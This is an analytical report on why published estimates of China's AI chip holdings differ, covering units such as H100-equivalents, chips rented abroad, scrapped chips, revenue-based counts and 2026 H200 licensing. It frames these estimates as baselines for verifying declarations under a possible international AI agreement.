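# Why independent estimates of national AI chip stocks disagree

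## What outside estimates are for and where they stand

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor built for training or running artificial-intelligence models. Developers of large models link thousands of these chips together, so a country's holdings limit how many such models its companies can train and how many users they can serve. Most public work on national holdings concerns China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and judging the effect of the restrictions requires knowing roughly how many chips China has despite them. Nobody outside China has published a count, and the estimates several analysts have published differ by hundreds of thousands of chips or more.

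Outside estimates of a country's AI chip stock could also help check what its government declares under an international AI agreement. Proposed agreements would cap the size of data centres or the amount of computation used to train one model, and a government that joined one might have to declare how many AI chips it holds. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) assume that some party will try to hide data centres or training runs, and they argue that states are more likely to accept rules if they can detect violations.

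A government's first declaration of its chips is especially hard to check. Inspectors can test a second declaration against the first by adding the chips bought since and subtracting those scrapped, and they can visit the sites the government has listed. Neither step helps with chips left out at the start. If the first declaration omits 300,000 chips, every later one can be consistent with it and still be 300,000 short. To notice the gap, inspectors need an external baseline, an estimate of the stock made without the government's help. Nuclear inspectors already do something similar. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it about their nuclear activities.

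A baseline is more useful when its range of uncertainty is narrower. If outside analysts estimate 1.9 million chips and a government declares 1.5 million, the 400,000-chip gap is grounds for suspicion only if the analysts have good reason to think the true number is not 1.5 million.

Nobody can establish the baseline by counting chips directly. Satellites can detect a data centre's cooling equipment and heat, but not the number and model of the chips inside. Electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing a site does, but Wasil and colleagues expect coarse measurements to reveal only large violations, and an operator can hide the load by putting the data centre inside a power plant. Customs records miss chips made domestically, and they can also contradict each other. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8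 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Company accounts help, but they leave gaps. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. It did not disclose how much of that came from its H200 chip, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Estimates of how many chips Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would make in 2025 also differ widely. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 AI chips for the whole of China, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 from that company alone.

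### The chips and the export-control dates

Companies report their legal sales, but smugglers don't report theirs, so how an analyst can count a chip depends on when US export law made it illegal to sell to China. Selling a smuggled chip inside China doesn't break Chinese law, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's 2020 A100, including the newer H100. The department based its limits on arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which roughly matched the A100 and the H100 in arithmetic speed but had lower network bandwidth. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the first of two articles in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese customers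 bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the department barred those exports too, in October 2023.

The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but high memory bandwidth, which made it well suited to running trained models. By ChinaTalk's figures, Nvidia sold nearly 1.5 million to Chinese buyers before the United States imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. The United States lifted the restriction that July, but China then restricted imports, and Epoch AI reports that sales did not resume. McGuire interprets China's restrictions as a bargaining move to obtain better chips.

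On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of a better chip, the H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications case by case. The rules required, among other things, that the chips be tested in the United States and that shipments to China and Macau not exceed half the volume sold to American customers for domestic use. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

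The US allows H200s to be sold to China under licence, but few have reached Chinese data centres. People familiar with the matter told Reuters in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. One of them said several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and gave no reason. Its forecast for the next quarter excludes Chinese data-centre revenue (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), so a revival of H20 sales does not appear imminent either. Three days later, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in the policy that permits H200 sales (International Business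 Times, *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*).

Washington has never approved sales of Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200. President Trump suggested in November that this might change in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The dates for American sales do not apply to Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, which are Chinese products, but US rules limit where Huawei can have them made and with what equipment.

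| Chip | H100e per chip | Sale to China under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | Legal until October 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 0.32 | Legal until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1.0 | Legal until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | Illegal since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | Legal until April 2025; restriction lifted July 2025, but Beijing limits imports |
| Nvidia H200 | about 1.0 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
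| Nvidia B200 | about 2.5 | Never approved |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | Chinese product |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | Chinese product |

### Units and ranges

The middle column is in H100-equivalents (H100e), the unit most estimators use to add up different kinds of chips. A chip's value in H100e is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of one Nvidia H100. Most of the ratios above come from dividing ChinaTalk's H100e totals by its chip counts. ChinaTalk counts 1.5 million H20s, which come to only about 224,000 H100e because each is worth 0.15. Comparing one analyst's chip count with another's H100e total can therefore make the two appear to disagree when they don't.

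A stock is what a country holds on a given date, and a flow is what it acquires during a period. The chips that smugglers brought into China during 2025, about 312,000 H100e on ChinaTalk's estimate, are a flow. The roughly 452,000 H100e that had accumulated by the end of that year are part of the stock. A declaration would report a stock, but nearly all the evidence available to outsiders concerns flows, so they have to estimate the stock by adding up several years of purchases.

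Stock figures also go out of date quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. With steady growth at that rate, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold would have been sold in the latest twelve months. China's purchases have been much less steady because they depend on two governments, but a total for the end of 2025 is still a poor guide to the end of 2026.

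Estimators usually express their uncertainty as a 90% interval, a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. ChinaTalk's interval for all the computing power available to China runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e. Nobody has a random sample of China's chips from which to calculate a margin of error, so these intervals depend largely on the estimator's judgement about each input.

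Analysts turn those judgements into a range for the total by running a Monte Carlo simulation. An estimate of smuggling might multiply the number of sellers in China by the chips each one sells in a year, both of them uncertain. The analyst gives each input a range of plausible values, and a computer repeatedly draws one value from each and multiplies them. One draw might pair 50 sellers with 3,000 chips each, for 150,000 chips; another might pair 120 sellers with 400 chips each, for 48,000. ChinaTalk made 200,000 draws for its 2025 smuggling figure, using its own inputs. The middle result is the median, and cutting off the lowest and highest 5% leaves the 90% interval. The simulation adds no evidence, so if the analyst's range for sellers is wrong, the total will be wrong too, however many draws the computer makes.

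### The published totals

ChinaTalk's first article, by Aqib Zakaria, makes a supply-side estimate by adding up the chips that China has acquired. Its total of 2.8 million H100e includes about 1.03 million in data centres abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. The estimates for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million. This sum is approximate because the medians of lopsided distributions do not add exactly.

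Epoch AI's April 2026 report on smuggling also implies a total for China. It puts the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted at nearly 300,000 H100e, a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. Legal and domestic chips therefore total about 1.2 million H100e. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled gives about 1.9 million, which is consistent with the report's statement that smuggled chips are roughly a third of the total.

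Nick Corvino instead inferred the number of chips from the computing work that China's AI industry does, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. China's government also publishes a total, but in EFLOPS (10^18 calculations per second). The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* reported the industry ministry's figure in April 2026.

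| Source | Date of the stock | Coverage | Total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply side | About end of 2025 | Chips in China plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8–4.8 million (90% interval) |
| ChinaTalk, in-country parts | About end of 2025 | Legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production | About 1.8 million H100e (by addition) | None for the sum |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | End of 2025 | Same three parts; no cloud computing abroad | About 1.9 million H100e (by arithmetic) | None for the total; smuggled part 0.29–1.6 million (90% interval) |
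| ChinaTalk, demand side | About start of 2026 | Chips needed for China's AI workloads | 2.8 million H100e | 1.9–5.6 million (sensitivity range) |
| China's industry ministry | Reported April 2026 | National computing power | 1,882 EFLOPS | None |

It would be a mistake to rely on the match between the two figures of 2.8 million for a declaration, even though it looks like strong confirmation. ChinaTalk's writers, who did not compare notes until both had finished, took some encouragement from it.

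The supply-side estimate includes 1.03 million chips outside China, which a declaration of domestic holdings would not cover, while the demand-side estimate does not separate chips by location. The demand-side range also differs in kind from the supply-side range. Corvino got 1.9 million by assuming that 30% of all the chips are busy at a given moment, and 5.6 million by assuming 10%. He gave neither assumption a probability. He acknowledges that both articles may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

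The in-country totals of 1.8 and 1.9 million are the ones to use for a declaration of chips on Chinese soil. They are close, although Epoch AI estimates about 200,000 more smuggled H100e than ChinaTalk and somewhat fewer from the other sources. Their closeness is a poor guide to their uncertainty. Even if Epoch AI's 1.2 million for legal and domestic chips is exactly right, its interval for smuggled chips alone would allow a total from about 1.5 million to 2.8 million.

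The official figure is the closest thing to a declaration so far, but it doesn't include a number of chips. Converting it into H100e requires knowing the numerical precision of the calculations, because a chip performs more 8-bit than 16-bit operations per second.

None of these totals includes the H200 trade of 2026. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong amount to roughly 600,000 H100e, a third of ChinaTalk's in-country total, so a single decision in Beijing could make the end-2025 figures badly out of date. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China made itself.

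The stock inside the country comes from legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production. ChinaTalk estimates legal imports at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000, and is most confident about this part because the sellers are public companies. Its figure for smuggled chips is almost the same, 452,000, but the interval is more than six times as wide, from about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Domestic production is the largest source at about 904,000, with an interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. ChinaTalk counts all of Huawei's Ascend chips as domestic, although McGuire reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million of the silicon dies for them in 2023 and 2024.

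## What gets counted: units, location and working chips

Two analysts who agreed about every chip China had bought could still publish totals that differ by a million. One might include chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents, while the other counts only chips in China. They might also measure a chip's computing power differently, or disagree about whether to count worn-out chips. A government faces the same choices when it declares its chips, so an honest declaration can differ from an accurate outside estimate.

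### Number of chips or computing power

ChinaTalk's figures for legal Nvidia imports show how much the unit matters.

| Chip | Number bought | Share of chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 10% | 62,000 | 14% |
| A800 | 121,000 | 6% | 38,000 | 9% |
| H800 | 116,000 | 6% | 116,000 | 26% |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 77% | 224,000 | 51% |
| All four | 1.93 million | | about 440,000 | |

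H20s make up more than three-quarters of the chips but only about half of the computing power. H800s make up 6% of the chips and a quarter of the power. A government that left 300,000 H20s out of its declaration would hide 45,000 H100e, whereas leaving out 300,000 H800s would hide 300,000 H100e.

But H100e counts only peak arithmetic speed, which understates how well an H20 runs a trained model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. The arithmetic circuits often sit idle during these reads, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Arithmetic speed matters more in training, because the chip processes many tokens together and uses each parameter it reads in many calculations.

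The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says the H20 runs models about 20% faster than the H100, despite its low value in H100e. IFP also cites reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C runs models at about 60% of the H100's speed. The H200 and H100 have the same logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, so they are worth about the same in H100e. But IFP notes that the H200 runs models better because its memory is more advanced and comes in six stacks rather than five.

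| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Speed at running models (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 1.0 | more than 1 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | about 0.6 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | about 1.2 |

The choice of measure can change whether Huawei or the H20 trade appears to have contributed more. ChinaTalk counts about 650,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, worth 499,000 H100 equivalents by peak arithmetic, more than twice as much as all the H20s. With IFP's ratios for running models, the 910Cs would be worth about 390,000 H100s and the H20s about 1.8 million. IFP's ratios are rough, though, and the H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because each parameter it reads is then used in more calculations.

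ChinaTalk recognises the problem but uses peak arithmetic because it lacks a better unit. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and for communication between chips. Epoch AI used it to estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. H100e is a reasonable unit for an agreement that limits training, but it would leave out most of the value of China's H20s in an agreement that limits how many models a country can run.

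### Disputed specifications

Even analysts who agree to use H100e need a speed for each chip, and public sources disagree about Huawei's. They rate the Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI, partly because the chip comes in several variants. Its 8-bit speed is twice that, at 560 to 800 trillion operations per second, compared with about 1,980 trillion for the H100, so one 910B is worth between 0.28 and 0.40 H100e. ChinaTalk's count of roughly 600,000 910Bs therefore comes to 170,000 H100e at the lowest rating and 243,000 at the highest.

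Sources agree more closely about the 910C, at 780 to 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second. But Huawei has published no 8-bit figure, so Epoch AI assumes that the 910C, like the 910B, doubles its speed at 8 bits. ChinaTalk's total for domestic chips depends heavily on that assumption, because more than half of it comes from the 910C. Not every Chinese chip doubles its speed at 8 bits. Public reports put the Siyuan 590, made by Huawei's smaller rival Cambricon, at 345 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 512 trillion at 8 bits, only about 1.5 times as fast.

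ChinaTalk's interval for domestic production is 540,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) wide. It attributes this width mainly to the conversion of chips into H100e and only partly to uncertainty about the number of chips. The 910B's published range accounts for only 73,000 H100e of the width. ChinaTalk also considers it an open question whether Chinese chips reach the speeds their makers promise, which can't be determined from published specifications.

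### Chips outside China

Chinese companies use many chips that have never entered China. US law forbids Nvidia from selling them B200s but allows them to rent the chips abroad. In December 2025 Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100e. Carnegie adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, which may be as long as the chips last.

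ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e for all such access has a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria gave each known project a range of possible sizes. The most important was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving TikTok's owner ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. He added ranges for other data centres in Asia, Europe and the United States, using tender documents and other reports. He then multiplied the result by an uncertain factor to allow for undiscovered access. That factor is a guess, because tender documents can't show how large it should be.

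King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set much wider bounds, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. The lower bound adds up rentals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper bound, King started with the Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold since 2022, roughly 20 million H100e. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left about 16 million. Subtracting the data centres that serve leading American AI developers left 11 million, and examining Nvidia's smaller customers more closely reduced this to 9 million.

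The 9 million figure covers everything on the rental market, so Chinese companies could reach it only by renting all of it. King considers the lower figure more likely if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1 million is consistent with that, especially as it includes clusters Chinese companies built for themselves abroad. King also calculates that 1 million H100e would increase the computing power available to China by at least 80%, which implies a domestic stock of no more than 1.25 million. Compared with ChinaTalk's in-country total of 1.8 million, the increase is about 57%.

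Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth, but that seems too pessimistic given Carnegie's report. An agreement meant to limit training would therefore have to cover these chips somewhere, though not necessarily in China's declaration.

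Epoch AI separates ownership from use in its data on companies. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, so a list of owners would credit them with very little. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a second dataset, which assigns computing power to the developers that use it. A chip's owner and user can also be from different countries. Tencent, a Chinese company, uses 15,000 B200s that are in Japan and belong to a Japanese company. Both countries would report these chips if Japan declared chips by location and China declared them by user, but neither would report them if China declared by location and Japan left out chips reserved for foreigners.

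### Scrapped, failed and stored chips

Most published totals are sums of purchases, so they still include chips that have burnt out or been scrapped. ChinaTalk acknowledges that it does not subtract burnt-out chips. Epoch AI thinks an Nvidia chip typically lasts three to six years, but it also leaves retirements out of its model for simplicity.

Applying both lifetimes to the 440,000 H100e of legal Nvidia imports shows how much a total could fall when chips past their lifetime are excluded. The calculation uses the dates when Nvidia could sell each chip to China and assumes no further purchases.

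| Date | H100e left if chips last six years | H100e left if chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 440,000 | up to 378,000 |
| End of 2026 | 378,000–440,000 | 224,000 |
| May 2028 | 378,000–440,000 | 0 |

Retirement hardly affects the estimates for the end of 2025. Even with a three-year lifetime, the A100s retired by then account for only about 3% of the 1.8 million H100e in China, because most of the smuggled chips and Huawei's chips date from 2024 or 2025. By May 2028, the same purchase records are consistent with nearly 400,000 working H100e or none, depending on the assumed lifetime. The longer lifetime seems more plausible for China, where export controls make old chips hard to replace, though this is inferred from incentives rather than measured.

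Some chips also fail early. If, for illustration, 5% broke down permanently each year and the average chip had been running for a year, about 90,000 of the 1.8 million H100e would no longer work. Smuggled chips may fail permanently more often than legal ones because Nvidia won't service them, although ChinaTalk notes that nobody knows how well other engineers can repair them.

New chips raise the opposite problem, since a total can include them months before they are in use. Epoch AI generally tries to count chips when they are delivered, even if they haven't been installed. Companies can be vague about the difference. Amazon said in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", and Epoch AI was unsure whether that meant delivered or operating. Corvino's demand-side total for ChinaTalk also includes chips in transit, in reserve and idle between training runs.

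The Federal Reserve (2026) is much stricter. Its staff chart computing clusters using Epoch AI's data, but they include only verified systems for China and describe the result as a lower bound. It would be hard to explain a declaration below that figure, but not one well above it.

### Rules a declaration would need

Before anyone could compare a declaration with an outside estimate, the parties would have to agree on several definitions.

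- What is one chip? Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed sales of 6 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI explains that each has two dies and that he counted them separately, so the usual figure is 3 million.
- Which chips are powerful enough to include? A US rule from early 2025, since abandoned, limited many countries' imports over three years to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that chips below a performance threshold, including the H20, did not count towards the limit. Under the same threshold, a declaration could omit all 1.5 million of China's H20s.
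- How should governments report computing power? The safest course is to list the number of each model and variant. Inspectors could then apply the same conversion to the declaration and to the outside estimate, and change it later if they learned more about a chip. A single total in H100e would make that impossible. If the parties did want a total, they would have to specify, as Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* does, that speeds are for "dense" operations. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high, which a chip reaches only by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation.
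- Whose chips does a country declare? Location is the easiest rule to inspect, but it works only if the countries that host Chinese customers make declarations too. The parties would also have to say whether Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose, which would decide whether China had to declare the H200s held up there.
- On what date? ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggling in 2025 and Epoch AI's for Huawei's production that year together come to about 840,000 H100e, or 70,000 a month. An outside estimate made three months after the declaration date could therefore be 210,000 too high without anyone having hidden a chip.
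- When does a chip enter the count, and when does it leave? Counting from delivery would prevent a government from keeping new chips out of its declaration by storing them in a warehouse. Removing old chips requires evidence, such as serial numbers and supervised destruction. Otherwise a government with 200,000 chips missing from its declaration could say that it had scrapped them, and with lifetimes of three to six years, outsiders could not easily prove it wrong.

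## Counting legal imports from sales revenue

Nvidia does not publish how many chips it sells in China, but as a public company it has to report its revenue every quarter. Analysts estimate how much of that revenue came from each chip model sold to China, then divide by the model's average price. ChinaTalk takes its counts of legal imports from a dataset built this way, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps.

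1. Start with compute revenue. Nvidia's data-centre division sells chips and servers ("compute") as well as the cables and switches that connect them ("networking"). Compute has made up 80–85% of the division's revenue in recent years. In fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, it came to $102.3 billion.
2. Remove software and rented computing, which brought in about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95–99% of compute revenue.
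3. Divide the rest among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives discuss the mix on earnings calls. Epoch AI attributes about 20% of revenue to the A800 and H800 together while they were legal, and about 13% to the H20 from February 2024 to April 2025.
4. Divide each model's revenue by its average price. Nvidia rarely publishes prices, so Epoch AI sets a range for each chip from press reports and analysts' estimates.

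For the A100, the analyst also has to estimate China's share of sales, because Nvidia sold the chip worldwide. Nvidia has since disclosed how many chips of two generations it sold outside China, which provides a partial test of the method.

### The H20 as an example

Nvidia designed the H20 for China and sold nearly all of its H20s in little more than a year. Thirteen per cent of $102.3 billion is $13.3 billion, which would buy 1.09 million chips at $12,200 each, the middle of Epoch AI's range for 2024. H20 sales in the next quarter, which ended in April 2025, were $4.6 billion, or roughly 400,000 more chips at about $11,400 each. The total of 1.49 million is almost exactly ChinaTalk's figure.

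The same calculation with the price at each end of its range gives:

| Price in fiscal 2025 | Price in the next quarter | H20s sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $13,000 | 1.24 million | 186,000 |
| $12,200 | $11,400 | 1.49 million | 224,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 1.79 million | 268,000 |

The revenue share matters less. If the H20's share in fiscal 2025 were 12% instead of 13%, the count would fall by about 84,000 chips, or less than 13,000 H100e. The 13% is China's share of Nvidia's total revenue, so applying it to compute assumes that Chinese customers bought the same mix of products as everyone else. That assumption looks sound, because the $4.6 billion covers only H20s and was also about 13% of compute sales.

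The bottom of the price range seems too low for 2024. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report of $12,000 to $15,000 per card in February and a TechPowerUp report of $12,000 in July, but its own range starts at $10,000. Large customers may have negotiated discounts that the press missed. Even so, 1.79 million is better read as an upper bound than as a likely outcome.

An analyst who mistakenly used server prices would get a much lower count. Before the restrictions, a module of eight H20s sold in China for about 1.2 million yuan, or $172,000, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian report based on Reuters. That is $21,500 per chip, and dividing all $17.9 billion of H20 revenue by that price gives only about 830,000 chips.

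Most of the difference between the price of a server and the price of its chips goes to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which assemble most of the servers and charge for their own parts and labour. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that complete servers made up 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which would put the parts other than chips below 10% of that revenue. It doesn't calculate the premium exactly, but sets its price ranges wide enough to allow for it.

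Resale prices in China would be even more misleading. By late October 2026, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, CNA reports. That is over $110,000 per chip, about four times Nvidia's price.

### Why the A100 is harder to count

Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so analysts can attribute revenue from these models to buyers there. A100 revenue came from customers worldwide, so analysts have to estimate China's share. If Nvidia had, hypothetically, sold $8 billion of A100s at $12,200 each before the October 2022 ban, a Chinese share of 20% would mean 131,000 chips, and a share of 30% would mean 197,000.

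If a chip seller reports sales by the customer's billing address, it can attribute them to the wrong country. A Chinese company might have a subsidiary in Singapore pay for chips that it installs in Beijing, or it might pay from Beijing for chips that go to Malaysia. The first purchase would be counted under Singapore and the second under China.

The period that the A100 figure covers is also uncertain. ChinaTalk presents its 198,000 A100s as purchases over the two years before the ban, but Epoch AI's Nvidia model begins in 2022. If the figure comes straight from that model, it leaves out A100s that China bought in 2020 and 2021. Nvidia sold far fewer data-centre chips in those years, and many of those A100s may be near the end of their lives, so leaving them out probably has little effect on the estimate of working chips.

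ChinaTalk estimates legal imports at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. The total includes chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival. ChinaTalk attributes the width of the interval mainly to uncertainty about the A100. The table below shows a test of that explanation, which changes only the price of each Nvidia chip and holds its implied revenue fixed.

| Chip | ChinaTalk's count | Price range | H100e at highest price | H100e at lowest price |
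|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | $10,000–15,000 | 51,000 | 76,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | $10,000–15,000 | 31,000 | 47,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | $25,000–35,000 | 98,000 | 138,000 |
| H20 | 1.5 million | $10,000–15,000, then $10,000–13,000 | 186,000 | 268,000 |

Price uncertainty moves the H20 total by 82,000 H100e and the A100 total by only 25,000. The A100 could still be the larger source of uncertainty, but only if China's share of sales were extremely uncertain. To reach 570,000 H100e through the A100 alone, China would have to have bought about 540,000 A100s for $6.6 billion. By comparison, Nvidia's worldwide compute revenue was $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023, when the H100 began to replace the A100. The H20's price probably accounts for more of the uncertainty than ChinaTalk suggests.

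ChinaTalk's published interval seems cautious. With AMD's chips included, the total is about 388,000 H100e if all four prices are at the top of their ranges and 551,000 if all four are at the bottom. The published interval is close to that range, even though four separate price errors are unlikely to all go the same way. The extra width leaves room for mistakes about China's share of A100s, and ChinaTalk says it also allows for a pending order of AMD chips by the Chinese internet company Alibaba.

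A mistake in dividing revenue between the A800 and H800 would affect the total in H100e less than the number of chips. Moving $500 million from the A800 to the H800 removes about 41,000 A800s and adds 17,000 H800s, so the number of chips falls by 24,000. The total in H100e rises by only 4,000, because the H800 cost more but was also about three times as powerful.

### AMD's smaller and less certain contribution

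AMD does not report revenue from its Instinct AI chips separately from revenue from its other data-centre processors. Epoch AI starts from the company's statements that Instinct sales exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that sales of the MI300 series first passed $1 billion in a quarter that spring. It uses these figures to estimate sales in the other quarters, assigns each model a share based on launch dates and known customers, and runs a Monte Carlo simulation over prices and shares. The estimate is much less precise for 2025. In the second quarter, Instinct may have made up anywhere from 25% to 40% of AMD's data-centre revenue.

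ChinaTalk credits China with 3,000 MI250Xs, which AMD sold worldwide, and 32,500 MI308Xs, which AMD designed for China. Together, these chips add about 22,000 H100e. ChinaTalk attributes the MI308X count to Epoch AI's data, but Epoch AI says in its methodology that it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped the chip in high volume.

The conversion also looks odd. In ChinaTalk's figures, one MI308X equals 0.66 H100e, more than four times the H20's 0.15, even though ChinaTalk describes the MI308X as AMD's equivalent of the H20. If the two chips had the same arithmetic speed, AMD's contribution would be about 5,000 H100e and the total for legal imports about 446,000. The difference is well within the interval.

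### Why other published counts are lower or higher

Several sources give a figure of about one million H20s rather than 1.5 million, mostly because the estimates cover different dates. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts put H20 shipments in 2024 at about one million, worth over $12 billion. The revenue method gives 1.09 million for fiscal 2025, based on sales of $13.3 billion. Nvidia began shipping the H20 in February 2024, so the calendar year contains eleven months of sales and the fiscal year about twelve. Eleven-twelfths of the fiscal-year figures is one million chips and $12.2 billion, which closely matches the analysts' estimate. However, the analysts may have started from the same Nvidia accounts, in which case the match confirms little beyond the arithmetic.

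*Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) also puts legal deliveries in 2024 at roughly one million Nvidia chips, but describes most of them as H800s and H20s. The United States had barred H800 sales in October 2023, so legal deliveries in 2024 were probably almost all H20s. A million H20s are worth 150,000 H100e, and counting half of them as H800s would raise the total to 575,000.

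IFP wrote in April 2025 that China already had roughly one million H20s and that its largest internet companies had ordered another 1.3 million for more than $16 billion. The revenue method puts the stock at 1.5 million at the end of April, because it includes about 400,000 sold since the start of February. Adding the whole order to IFP's estimate of the existing stock gives 2.3 million. That is too high because the licence requirement came in April, and even if every H20 sold in the quarter belonged to the order, about 900,000 of the ordered chips were never delivered.

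Few orders turned into sales even after Washington lifted the restriction. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. That is about 4,400 chips, in a quarter when total revenue was $57 billion (Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025)).

Counts by market-research firms can be harder to reconcile because the firms don't always say which models they include. Omdia, for example, estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024, but Epoch AI could not tell how many were the new Trainium2 rather than older models with about 30% of its computing power. A shipment count for China that combined H20s with H800s would have the same problem.

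### Licensed sales in 2026

For most chips sold to China before the H200, an analyst could assume that a chip sold was a chip in China. That assumption became unreliable with the H200, because Washington had to approve the buyer, the chip had to pass through the United States for inspection, and Beijing had to let it in. The US approved ten buyers and set a cap tied to American sales, which doesn't give a specific number of chips. There are chip counts for the other stages, but they differ enormously from one stage to the next.

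| Stage | H200s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese companies, December 2025 | More than 2 million | ServerNews |
| Beijing's possible total approvals, reported July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | CNA |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | CNA |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | At most about 89,000 | Calculated from revenue |
| Received by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each | CNA |

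The orders were a poor guide to imports. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock when customers asked for more than two million, ServerNews reports, and the Chinese government had not decided whether to allow any into the country. Chinese regulators were considering whether to require companies to buy domestic chips as a condition of importing H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

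The sales figure comes from the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products that Nvidia sold to China that quarter, about 2% of its revenue according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At the $27,000 price that ServerNews gives for an H200, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. The sales could represent less computing power than this for two reasons. If Nvidia added the full 25% US import duty to its price, the same revenue would represent about 71,000 chips. The licensed Hopper products are also not necessarily all H200s, as Financial Express points out. At the extreme, if they were all H20s at the 2025 price, Nvidia would have sold about 210,000 chips, but with a combined computing power of only about 32,000 H100e.

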